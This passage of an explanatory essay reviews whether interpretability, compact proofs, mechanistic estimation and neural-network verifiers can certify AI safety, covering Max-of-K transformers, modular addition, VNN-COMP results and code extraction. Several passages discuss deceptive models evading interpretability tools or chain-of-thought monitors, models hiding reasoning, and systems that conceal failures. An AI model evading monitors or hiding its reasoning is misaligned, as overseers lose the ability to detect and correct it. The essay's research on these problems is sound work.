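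Examining a model's internals can also reveal knowledge that the model supposedly lacks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined open models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. These models scored worse on questions about the subject, but most of the training methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and studying individual neurons helped to show how. An auditor who relied on the test scores would have been too optimistic. However, a failure to find the knowledge inside the models would have been only weak evidence that it was gone.

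To close this gap, researchers would have to establish limits on what the unexplained part of a model can do. Some are trying to derive these limits by turning explanations into proofs.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers turned from studying neurons to studying learned features because of a theory called superposition. It holds that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping sets of neurons, so researchers cannot interpret the neurons one by one. The most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who helped make the original case for superposition, now says that he and others misread the evidence, and that this neuron was responding to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

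Cammarata retrained that image model with a more modern architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. He proposes that neurons in language models usually acquire extra meanings by extending an old one. A neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last meanings would think they were unrelated.

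He estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He notes that these numbers depend on how weak an activation one counts and what one regards as a single job.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied an open model with 35 billion parameters that uses only some of its blocks of neurons for each token. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks, the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and another model, given only the description, could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The researchers add that some neurons have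 several unrelated functions.

Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic reached a similar view of single neurons in the first part of their work. They add that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which stand for concepts related to the fact. On their account, knowledge is spread across many neurons but is still readable.

Evidence is mixed on whether neurons are as good as learned features. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly beat neurons on their measures. Arora and colleagues later found that neurons were as sparse as autoencoder features, and built a circuit-tracing method on them. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch.

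An explanation of a single prediction may get longer as models grow, even if each neuron in it is perfectly clear. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep error from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

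If Cammarata is right, coverage should improve greatly, because AI agents could label millions of neurons. Some problems with faithfulness would also disappear, since researchers would be studying the model's own parts instead of a replacement that might work differently. They would have less reason to argue over which set of learned features to use. These changes would make diagnosis and monitoring less laborious and probably better.

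These explanations would be much less useful for a certificate. A model with a million neurons has two million cases if positive and negative activations are counted separately, so leaving 2–4% unexplained means 40,000 to 80,000 cases without an explanation. The 2.9% rise in error is also an average over ordinary text. A mechanism that responds only to one secret phrase would hardly affect that average, so weak activations that look dispensable could still matter on an input an attacker chooses. Even a good label for every neuron does not explain how thousands of them act together, or what the attention heads do.

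### Using interpretability without a guarantee

Few people in the field now say that their explanations could certify a powerful model. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November 2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, which they expect may widen as models grow. They warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. This is close to what Tegmark and Omohundro say, but Barez, Wu and colleagues draw a different lesson. They set out a common framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms, and they study how to combine evidence from inside a model with evidence from its behaviour.

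In 2025 Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, writing in a personal capacity, made the best-known case that interpretability can't provide highly reliable safeguards. He used to think it was the realistic path to them, because a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal computations. He now thinks this argument holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Researchers have no ground truth to check explanations against, and models seem to have many odd special cases alongside their clean structure. A clever model might also learn to compute in ways the tools can't read. His most damaging objection for certification is that nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough to rule out deception, or whether it would take 99.99%.

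Nanda therefore treats interpretability as one layer of defence among several. A layer can be useful even if it is worse than the others. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning catches 90 of every 100 deceptive actions, and a probe on the model's activations catches 60. If the probe catches 5 of the 10 that the first monitor misses, using both cuts the number missed from 10 to 5. The benefit shrinks if a model trying to evade both can make them miss the same actions.

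In 2025 Nanda thought that reading a model's written reasoning was probably an easier way to make progress than interpretability. Reading that reasoning has since become a weaker safeguard. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Interpretability is therefore more valuable as a safeguard, though it is no more reliable than before.

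In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) accept that evidence about a model's mechanisms is useful, but argue that permission to deploy the model should not depend on it. In their view, such evidence isn't necessary when people can check the outputs independently, and it isn't sufficient because a model can contain the right information and fail to act on it. They cite a clinical study with a gap of 53 percentage points between how well a model's internal representations revealed a hazard and how often its output reflected it.

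Their comparison is with surgeons. Nobody needs a theory of a surgeon's brain before allowing an operation, since exams, supervision, liability and the threat of losing a licence do the work instead. For AI they want permission to attach to a particular use, and they list six requirements:

- most real use falls within the authorised purpose;
- someone can check the outputs;
- the deployer monitors for failures after release;
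- a named party is responsible;
- people affected can appeal;
- there is a procedure for withdrawing permission.

Each of the six requirements scores 1 if it is present and well documented and 0 otherwise. The overall score is the lowest of the six, so a system fails if it scores 0 on any of them. For example, a credit-scoring program with a flawless formal proof would still fail if rejected applicants had no way to appeal.

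The scheme's weak point is that institutions rarely do what it requires. Konrad and colleagues themselves cite a review which found that only 9.0% of documents for AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration included a forward-looking study of performance after release.

Tegmark and Omohundro could accept most of this for medicine or credit. They agree with Nanda, and with Konrad and colleagues, that an explanation of a network cannot guarantee its safety, and all of them value independent checks. Konrad and colleagues also call formal proofs decisive for questions within a precisely specified formal system. The two sides disagree about systems that might cause irreversible harm. A hospital can withdraw a surgeon's permission to operate after a bad outcome because the damage is limited and people notice it. Withdrawing an AI system's permission would come too late if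 its first serious failure were a catastrophe, and monitoring would not help much against a system that can conceal its failures.

Nanda's doubts extend beyond interpretability. He finds it implausible that anyone could be highly confident about a complex property of a complex system across unpredictable situations. If he is right, provable-safety advocates face the same difficulty whenever the property they want to prove is complex and concerns the outside world. For superintelligence, he lists three options: not building it, relying on less powerful AI systems to find better methods, or deploying it without reliable safeguards and accepting the risk. Tegmark and Omohundro reject the third option. Their proposal is a version of the second, with a proof checker so that nobody has to trust the AI systems.

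## Can an explanation of a network be turned into a proof about it?

Tegmark and Omohundro would replace a network with code and prove the code safe. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead used an explanation of a network to prove something about the network itself. Running a network on every input in a finite set proves how often it is right on that set. This requires no understanding of how the network works, but for most networks it would take far too long. An explanation can shorten the proof by showing that the network processes many inputs in the same way, so that checking a few of them is enough to prove the result for the rest.

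With this method, an explanation that fits the network badly weakens the certificate's guarantee but does not make it false. Gross and colleagues' proofs hold for every network of the same design, whether or not the explanation fits it.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues studied Max-of-K, the task of reading K whole numbers and outputting the largest. In the main experiments, K was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63. They trained 151 transformers from different random starting points, each with one attention head, no neurons and about 8,300 weights. They trained each network on less than 2.5% of the possible sequences, and on average the networks were right on 99.92% of all sequences.

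The researchers know that figure exactly because the task is small enough to test every possible input. Each of the four positions can hold any of 64 numbers, so there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences, and running a network on all of them takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations. Each number added to the sequence multiplies the count by 64. For sequences of 20 numbers (K = 20), there are about 10³⁶ possibilities, and testing them all would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3 did.

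### How knowing the mechanism shortens the proof

The networks turned out to use a simple method, in which the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so for the sequence 20, 23, 21, 22 the head puts about 71% of its attention on 23. For 18, 23, 18, 18, 23 gets more than 99%. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this rarely causes mistakes because only about one sequence in 7,000 contains only such small numbers.

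A head's output is a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't do more harm than the most harmful of them would do alone. Suppose a sequence ends in 7, its largest number, and two of the other three positions hold smaller numbers. If the network is right when both are 3 and when both are 5, in every order of the first three numbers, it is also right when one is 3 and the other 5. The proof therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Counted as in Gross and colleagues' algorithm, this reduces the 10,000 sequences of digits to 760 cases, and the 16.8 million real sequences to about 179,000. Reusing intermediate results reduces the work much further, and the whole proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force.

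This saving weakens the guarantee. In the same example, there are 3 × 7² = 147 sequences, because the two smaller numbers can go in three pairs of positions and each can be anything from 0 to 6. If the check succeeds for 0 to 5 but fails for 6, the proof counts only 3 × 6² = 108 sequences as right. It counts the other 39 as wrong, although the network may handle most of them correctly. Adding up all such groups gave a guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% on average, compared with the true accuracy of 99.92%.

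Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies, most of them designed so that the computation needed grows more slowly with the number of possible inputs. One shortcut assumes the worst about every number well below the largest instead of checking each smaller number separately. The proof then does not cover sequences whose second-largest number is close to the largest, about 6.9% of the total in the network they studied most closely. Other shortcuts replace the attention scores with a simple approximation and bound the error. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

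| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about much smaller numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the attention scores, with a careful limit on the error | 2²² | 67.5% |
| The same approximation, with a cheaper limit on the error | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

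The last two proofs save nothing much at this size, but their treatment of attention would grow more slowly in a larger network.

Better understanding can improve a guarantee without lengthening the proof. If one part of a network adds 10 to a score exactly when another subtracts 10, the total never changes, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately has to allow for a large drop. Gross and colleagues knew which parts varied together and which hardly varied, so they could account for most of the shared variation first. Without this step, the 70.2% guarantee in the table falls to 34.9%.

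They then tried the same strategies on another 604 networks. The three-number proof also worked on longer inputs, at least for networks of the same simple design. It guaranteed 94.1% accuracy for K = 5, 91.4% for K = 10 and 88.4% for K = 20, each in under two minutes.

### Small errors that add up

The drop from 67.5% to 31.6% comes from the obstacle that Gross and colleagues consider most serious. To compute an attention score, the network in effect multiplies four matrices (grids of weights). The explanation that the score depends only on a number's size accounts for nearly all of the result. In the network they studied most closely, the score rises by about 7 with each step up in size. After they removed the main patterns, the remainder could change the comparison between two numbers by less than 1.85, which is too little to make a smaller number outscore a larger one.

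However, finding the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying the matrices together, which the shorter proof is meant to avoid. Instead, one can measure what is left over in each matrix separately and assume that the leftovers combine in the worst possible way. Their best method for doing this with little computation gave a limit of 97, and a cruder one gave 2,732. An error of 97 could cancel a lead of about 14 steps, so the proof can't cover many sequences that the network gets right.

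Gross and colleagues call these errors "structureless". The errors look like random noise, which mostly cancels out, but the researchers had no short proof that this happens in a particular network.

The problem gets worse with size. If 10,000 errors of size 1 have random signs, their sum is typically around 100, but a proof that has no information about the signs must allow for 10,000. The problem also gets worse with depth. A large square matrix of random weights, scaled to preserve the length of a typical input, still doubles the length of the input it stretches most. A proof that limits each layer separately must therefore allow an error to grow 1,024-fold over ten such layers, and about 10³⁰-fold over a hundred. Very few errors would be stretched this much at every layer, but a worst-case proof has to cover them, and an attacker could search for them.

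### Addition on a clock

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to a network with neurons. The network has 512 neurons and roughly 200,000 weights, and it adds two numbers from 0 to 58 as if on a clock with 59 hours, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. Earlier researchers had explained what goes into the layer of neurons and what comes out, but they had confirmed the step in between only by trying every input.

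Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral, the area under a curve:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the inputs, c is a candidate answer, k is one of a few frequencies the network uses, and φ runs from −π to π. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle, and the total area of the rectangles approximates the area under the curve.

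This explanation leads to a short proof because mathematicians can put an upper bound on the error of such a sum using the widths of the rectangles and the steepness of the curve. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of neurons and covers every a, b and c at once. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the bound was 48% to 70% of the correct value, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. The bound is loose partly because errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel, which the researchers couldn't account for efficiently. They calculated bounds for the 100 of their 151 trained networks in which every neuron's input and output frequencies matched.

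Their result shows how well one layer approximates an integral, and does not establish how often the whole network adds correctly. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves perfect accuracy on the same kind of task, but only for idealised networks built from cosine and square waves, as the number of neurons goes to infinity. This theorem supports an explanation of how networks add, but does not certify any trained network.

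### Proof length as a test of understanding

Compact proofs can also measure how well researchers understand a network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents them as a test for any explanation of a mechanism, however researchers arrived at it. A good explanation should allow a short proof of a bound close to the network's actual performance. Gross and colleagues also count the values that a proof has to look up because the explanation doesn't supply them. The brute-force proof looks up about a billion, and the three-number proof about 16,000.

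Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. Across all the strategies, though, proofs that used more understanding of the network gave weaker guarantees, because they also compressed it more and lost more detail.

By this test, researchers understand even tiny networks less well than their explanations suggest. For a network with 8,300 weights, Gross and colleagues turned the explanation "it attends to the largest number and copies it" into a proof that avoids both long lists of cases and large matrix multiplications, but this reduced the guaranteed accuracy by more than half. They regard the difficulties in their proofs as difficulties in understanding networks, and they leave open whether the approach can scale. Certifying a language model from an explanation would require a much better result on a network at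 least a hundred thousand times larger.

The results are awkward for provable-safety advocates too, since they weaken the claim that networks are too messy to verify directly. A trained network can have a provable property without anyone first replacing it with code, and the proof can be much shorter than brute force. (Most earlier verifiers for neural networks used no explanation of the mechanism, and usually covered only inputs close to a given example.)

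Still, Gross and colleagues proved only average accuracy, which is much weaker than safety. A guarantee of 95.3% leaves 4.7% of sequences uncovered, and an attacker could choose one of those. The proof does identify which groups of sequences it covers, so a cautious user could refuse the rest. That works here because the largest number in a sequence is clearly defined, but nobody has a formula for the right answer to every request a chatbot receives. The proofs also assume the network's arithmetic is exact, although real computers round their results. Gross and colleagues left that gap for later work.

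### Estimates instead of proofs

If worst-case assumptions about noise are what ruin these proofs, one alternative is to settle for guarantees about the typical case, as Gross and colleagues suggest. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, has made a version of this idea its main project. ARC has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, but it now aims for estimates, which can be wrong.

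ARC's 2025 post *Competing with sampling* calls these estimates mechanistic. They follow from the structure of the network and never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a program takes 100 bits, and a rough argument suggests that its average output is 0. Someone then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimate based on no other information would be 100/2¹⁰⁰, because it counts only the inputs that were checked. A higher estimate would require an explanation of why the program outputs 1.

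ARC conjectures that, with a suitable explanation, such an estimator can always do at least as well as random testing. If it has as much computing time as 1/ε² runs of the network would take, its error should satisfy

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × (variance of the output)

which is the error one would expect from testing 1/ε² random inputs. An explanation could cheat by simply containing the answer, so the full version of the conjecture requires good estimates, on average, for a whole family of randomly chosen questions about the network. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* nevertheless links the conjecture to a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability itself, one based on practical usefulness.

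The conjecture holds in at least one setting. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied networks made only of layers of neurons, with random weights. Their method starts from the averages and correlations of the inputs, works out approximately what these become after the first layer, and continues to the output without running a single input. More elaborate versions also track joint patterns among three or four neurons. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, a version of the method beats random testing once the layers are wide enough. (The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mostly used ReLU.)

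In tests with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat random testing by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate versions did worse than random testing. Depth is therefore a problem for estimates too. Greater width helps estimates but tends to hurt worst-case proofs.

The most promising result for safety concerns rare events. Using as much compute as about 5,700 random runs, the method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error below 30%. That many random runs would almost never produce even one such event. ARC hopes to estimate the probability of a catastrophic action in the same way, then train the model to reduce that probability without waiting for such an action to occur.

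Nobody has yet done this for a trained language model. Training gives weights a structure that random weights lack, and Wu and colleagues' guarantees don't cover it. By late 2025 ARC had made partial progress on a network with one hidden layer, in which only the final weights were trained. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one of ARC's researchers concedes that the group doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand" when it comes to learned structure. He adds that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". ARC has also spent little time on inputs as varied as real users' requests. Its public contest for better estimation methods, the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, is also about random networks.

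ARC plans to find the structure by watching training and recording each mechanism as it forms, because the finished weights may not reveal it. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from the code beyond what it does on each input. If a network's weights concealed its algorithm in this way, nobody could feasibly recover it by studying them after training. This possibility is also a problem for compact proofs, which rely on someone finding an explanation in the finished network.

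The explanations ARC has in mind could be as large and unreadable as the network. ARC does not require the estimator to confirm that an explanation is true, because a faithful record of training should make the explanation accurate. That may be enough for a developer who ran the training and wants to know how dangerous the model is. A regulator who receives the estimate would have to trust the developer's record, whereas proof-carrying code requires no such trust.

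## Why extract code instead of verifying the network itself?

Tegmark and Omohundro propose turning a network into code because they think networks are too messy to verify. But some tools already verify networks directly, without needing an explanation of how they work, and these tools have improved a great deal in the past ten years. Extracting code is worth the effort only if code avoids the obstacles that stop these tools.

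### How a verifier bounds a network

Consider a network with one input and two neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

The output stays between 0 and 1 for every x from 0 to 2. Up to x = 1, the second neuron gives zero, so the output is x. After that, the output is x − (x − 1) = 1. A verifier has to prove facts like this automatically, for networks that nobody could work through by hand.

The method that needs the least computation, interval bounds, tracks only the smallest and largest value each neuron can take. The first neuron outputs between 0 and 2. The second receives between −1 and 1, so it outputs between 0 and 1. The smallest possible difference is then 0 − 1 = −1 and the largest is 2 − 0 = 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the property, because the method does not account for both neurons receiving the same x. An output of 2 would need x to be 2 for the first neuron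 and at most 1 for the second.

Linear bounds keep that connection by trapping each neuron between two straight lines in x. The first neuron never receives a negative number, so it equals x exactly. On this range the second lies below the line x/2 and above the line a(x − 1), for any slope a from 0 to 1. Therefore

x − x/2 ≤ f(x) ≤ x − a(x − 1)

The left side is never below 0. With a = 0 the right side can reach 2, but with a = 1 it is always 1, which proves the property. Choosing good slopes matters so much that the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, searches for them by adjusting them step by step, much as developers train networks.

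In larger networks, even the best lines usually give inexact bounds, so the verifier splits the problem into cases. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, and it is linear in each case. In the example, only the second neuron needs splitting, which gives f(x) = x when x is below 1 and f(x) = 1 otherwise. But n neurons that could each be in either case produce up to 2ⁿ combinations, so 30 neurons can produce about a billion. Good verifiers therefore compute bounds first, split a neuron only where the bounds are too loose, then recompute the bounds and drop every case they settle.

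No known method is fast on every network. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, an early verifier, along with a proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed violation, but no known algorithm always finds one, or rules one out, quickly. The reason is that a network can contain a logic puzzle. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and take the condition "A or B or not C". The expression

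1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − (1 − C))

equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. Adding up one such expression for each of 400 conditions gives a network whose output can reach 400 only if some choice of true and false satisfies them all. (A few more neurons rule out inputs between 0 and 1.) A verifier that was fast on every network would solve every puzzle of this kind, and many other hard problems that reduce to them. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 100 test networks built on this idea. They are useful for catching faulty verifiers, because the person who made them knows the right answers.

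### From 300 neurons to 138 million weights

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft. One property is that the network's score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit if the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Checking such properties originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished.

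The latest results come from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Three tools settled all 186 problems about the aircraft networks within a limit of about two minutes each, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. The winner, α,β-CROWN, needed less than three seconds for most of the problems. MathWorks' commercial engineering software now includes the exercise as a worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

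Over the whole main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems. The table shows how it did on some of them.

| Networks | Weights | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
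| Image classifier VGG16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. In the VGG16 problems, the verifier must determine whether small changes to one photograph, in some cases to a single pixel, can alter the network's answer. Few neurons can switch on or off under such a small change, so the verifier has few cases to check separately. Transformers are harder because an attention head multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and straight lines approximate such products poorly. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because problems that a basic method could already solve were removed from the transformer set.

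Training a network to be easier to verify tends to make it less accurate. In one set of classifiers for small photographs, those trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in every pixel classify 84–85% of test images correctly, while those trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 classify only 57–58% correctly. At 8/255, the verifier could prove that the answer was both correct and stable for about 35% of the images.

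Most of the image problems concern robustness around a single example. A proof that no slight change to one photograph alters the answer does not cover other photographs. The aircraft properties each cover a whole region of situations, which is closer to what a safety engineer wants. This is possible because five numbers describe a situation completely.

The sentence classifiers show how this approach works on language. A language model first turns a sentence into 30 numbers, and a tiny second network uses them to decide, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The researchers who set the problems generated many rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box that contained the resulting lists of numbers, and asked whether the tiny network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The winner proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662. A new rewording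 may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence. The verification also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to a complete language model, GPT-2, which is old and small, with 124 million weights. It tests whether the model's choice of next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the prompt change slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. The method uses an error estimate, which the researchers multiply by a safety factor. A factor of 1.5 certified 54% of samples, but tests contradicted some of the certificates. The researchers then raised the factor to 2 and found no contradictions in 450 checks. This is good evidence that the factor is large enough, but the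 certificates are not proofs, because the researchers chose the factor by testing.

Newcomb and Ochoa's review of 46 studies, *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (2026), lists scaling to large, complex models among the field's persistent gaps. Tegmark and Omohundro are therefore right about current frontier models, though "too messy" understates the tools' progress on networks with narrow tasks.

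The tools also fall short of what provable-safety advocates want because they usually report "proved" without providing a proof that a small checker could confirm. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. They matter because verifiers contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample. ACT, which placed tenth overall, reported proving all 200 transformer properties, while the winner proved 123. ACT may be right, but the competition would have had trouble exposing a false claim of proof because the problems exclude every case in which a search had found a counterexample. Two researchers produced the second-place tool, Vibecheck, in two months by having Claude write the code. It had no recorded errors, but anyone using it on a dangerous system would have good reason to ask for proofs.

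### What code offers

The two-neuron network computes the same function as the formula min(max(x, 0), 1), which clamps x between 0 and 1. The formula makes the limits of the output visible, so the crude interval method now finds them exactly. For x from 0 to 2, max(x, 0) lies between 0 and 2, and the smaller of that and 1 lies between 0 and 1. The same argument works for every other x.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect similar benefits on a larger scale. Programmers divide software into modules, each with its own specification, and a proof about the whole program can use those specifications without re-examining the modules' code. A program that clamps numbers in a thousand places needs only one proof about clamping. Training doesn't divide a network into such modules. A verifier has to carry its bounds through the network layer by layer, and they tend to loosen, as they did in Gross and colleagues'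 proofs.

Code can also contain loops, and one short argument about a loop covers inputs of any length. The following Dafny program finds the largest number in a list, the task that Gross and colleagues gave their small transformers:

```
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
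{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The lines that begin with "invariant" state that, before and after every pass through the loop, m is at least as large as every number seen so far and is one of them. To prove this, it is enough to show that it holds at the start and that each pass preserves it. When the loop ends, the whole list has been seen, so m is the largest number in the list, as the specification requires. The same proof covers lists of four numbers or four million, and numbers of any size. The compact proof about the transformers needed a separate calculation for each length, and its guarantee weakened as the lists grew. However, someone has to supply the invariants, which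 Tegmark and Omohundro mention as one of the places where Dafny still needs help from its users.

Another advantage is exact arithmetic. The whole numbers in the Dafny program have no upper limit and never need rounding, but networks normally compute with rounded decimals. In the usual 32-bit format, numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. If x is 100 million, the computer rounds x − 1 back to x, and the two-neuron network returns 0 where the clamp returns 1. Rounding does no harm to this network when x is between 0 and 2. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that, because of rounding, violated a property on one machine but not on another. The 2026 competition responded by checking counterexamples on a single specified software version. This makes the results repeatable, but a borderline case could still come out differently elsewhere.

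Verification tools for ordinary software are also older and more varied than those for neural networks. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the 15th competition for software verifiers, while the competition for network verifiers has reached its 7th. This advantage is the weakest because it may not last. An AI-written tool came second in its first year, which suggests that a determined group can now catch up quickly.

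### When code is no easier to verify

Copying a network into code does not by itself make it easier to verify. If someone types ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) straight into a Python file, interval bounds on it still give −1 to 2. Similarly, a program could contain all 124 million weights of GPT-2 and multiply and add them in the right order. It would do exactly what the network does, and a verifier would have to check the same cases as before.

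A lookup table, at the other extreme, contains no arithmetic, and anyone can read any line of it. But GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a table of its answers to every ten-token prompt would need about 10⁴⁷ lines. Code helps only if it is much shorter than the list of cases it covers and its parts correspond to steps a proof can use.

The competition includes problems that show how a network's form affects the difficulty of verifying it. A program called ReLUSplitter rewrites a network as one that computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify, by replacing neurons that are always on or always off with ones that can be on or off depending on the input. The two leading tools settled all of these problems, but PyRAT, which came third overall, settled only 78%. If a rewrite can make verification harder without changing the function, a different rewrite may make it easier,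 and program extraction is a search for one that does.

Tegmark and Omohundro claim that a network's power lies in learning and not in execution, but this doesn't show that the program they need exists. That program must perform as well as the network and also have structure that a proof can use. A trained network is just one way to carry out a computation, and the printout of GPT-2 is another, but the printout is useless for their purpose because it lacks that structure. Their evidence is that older methods beat neural networks at some basic tasks, such as filling in the values of a function between known points when there are only a few inputs. These tasks are much simpler than what a chatbot does. If a network has learned thousands of unrelated exceptions, as Nanda suspects language models have, then a faithful program will contain thousands of exceptions too.

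Such a program might still be worth having. A table of capital cities is long and has no clever structure, but people can check its entries one by one and correct a wrong one without disturbing the others. Some properties are easy to prove however messy the program is. A program that only multiplies and adds can't open a file or send a message by itself, and neither can the original network. Properties that depend on what the output means are harder to prove.

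### Replacing the network or matching it

A proof about extracted code doesn't automatically apply to the network it came from. Real training rarely produces weights as tidy as those in the example. Suppose it produced this network instead:

g(x) = 1.02·ReLU(x) − 1.01·ReLU(x − 1)

Someone who examined g on inputs between 0 and 2 would probably describe it as a clamp, because the two never differ by more than 0.03 there. The clamp provably never exceeds 1, but g reaches 1.02 at x = 1 and 1.03 at x = 2. At x = 1,000, far outside the range that suggested the description, g reaches 11.01.

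A developer could respond by deploying the clamp and discarding g, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose. The proof then covers the code that runs, and the 0.03 matters only for quality.

If g has to stay in use, the developer needs a second proof that limits how far g can be from the clamp on every allowed input. If g stays within 0.03 of the clamp for inputs between 0 and 2, then it never exceeds 1.03 on those inputs. The two don't have to be exactly equivalent, provided that the property leaves some room for error. But g is a neural network, so the second proof involves the obstacles that extraction was supposed to avoid. The specification format that the competition introduced in 2026 allows one property to cover several networks, so a tool could in principle compare a network with an extracted program rewritten as a network. This comparison is trivial for two neurons, but for a frontier model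 it is at least as hard as any verification that researchers have managed so far.

An easier option is to keep the network and put a verified program after it. For example, clamping the output of g guarantees a result between 0 and 1, whatever g does. Newcomb and Ochoa include such methods, known as shielding, among their eight categories of formal methods for machine learning. Tegmark and Omohundro similarly suggest that even an inscrutable AI could be required to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. Shielding works only if a program can check whether an output is acceptable, which is simple for a number between 0 and 1 but not for medical advice.

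### Singh's case for certifying models directly

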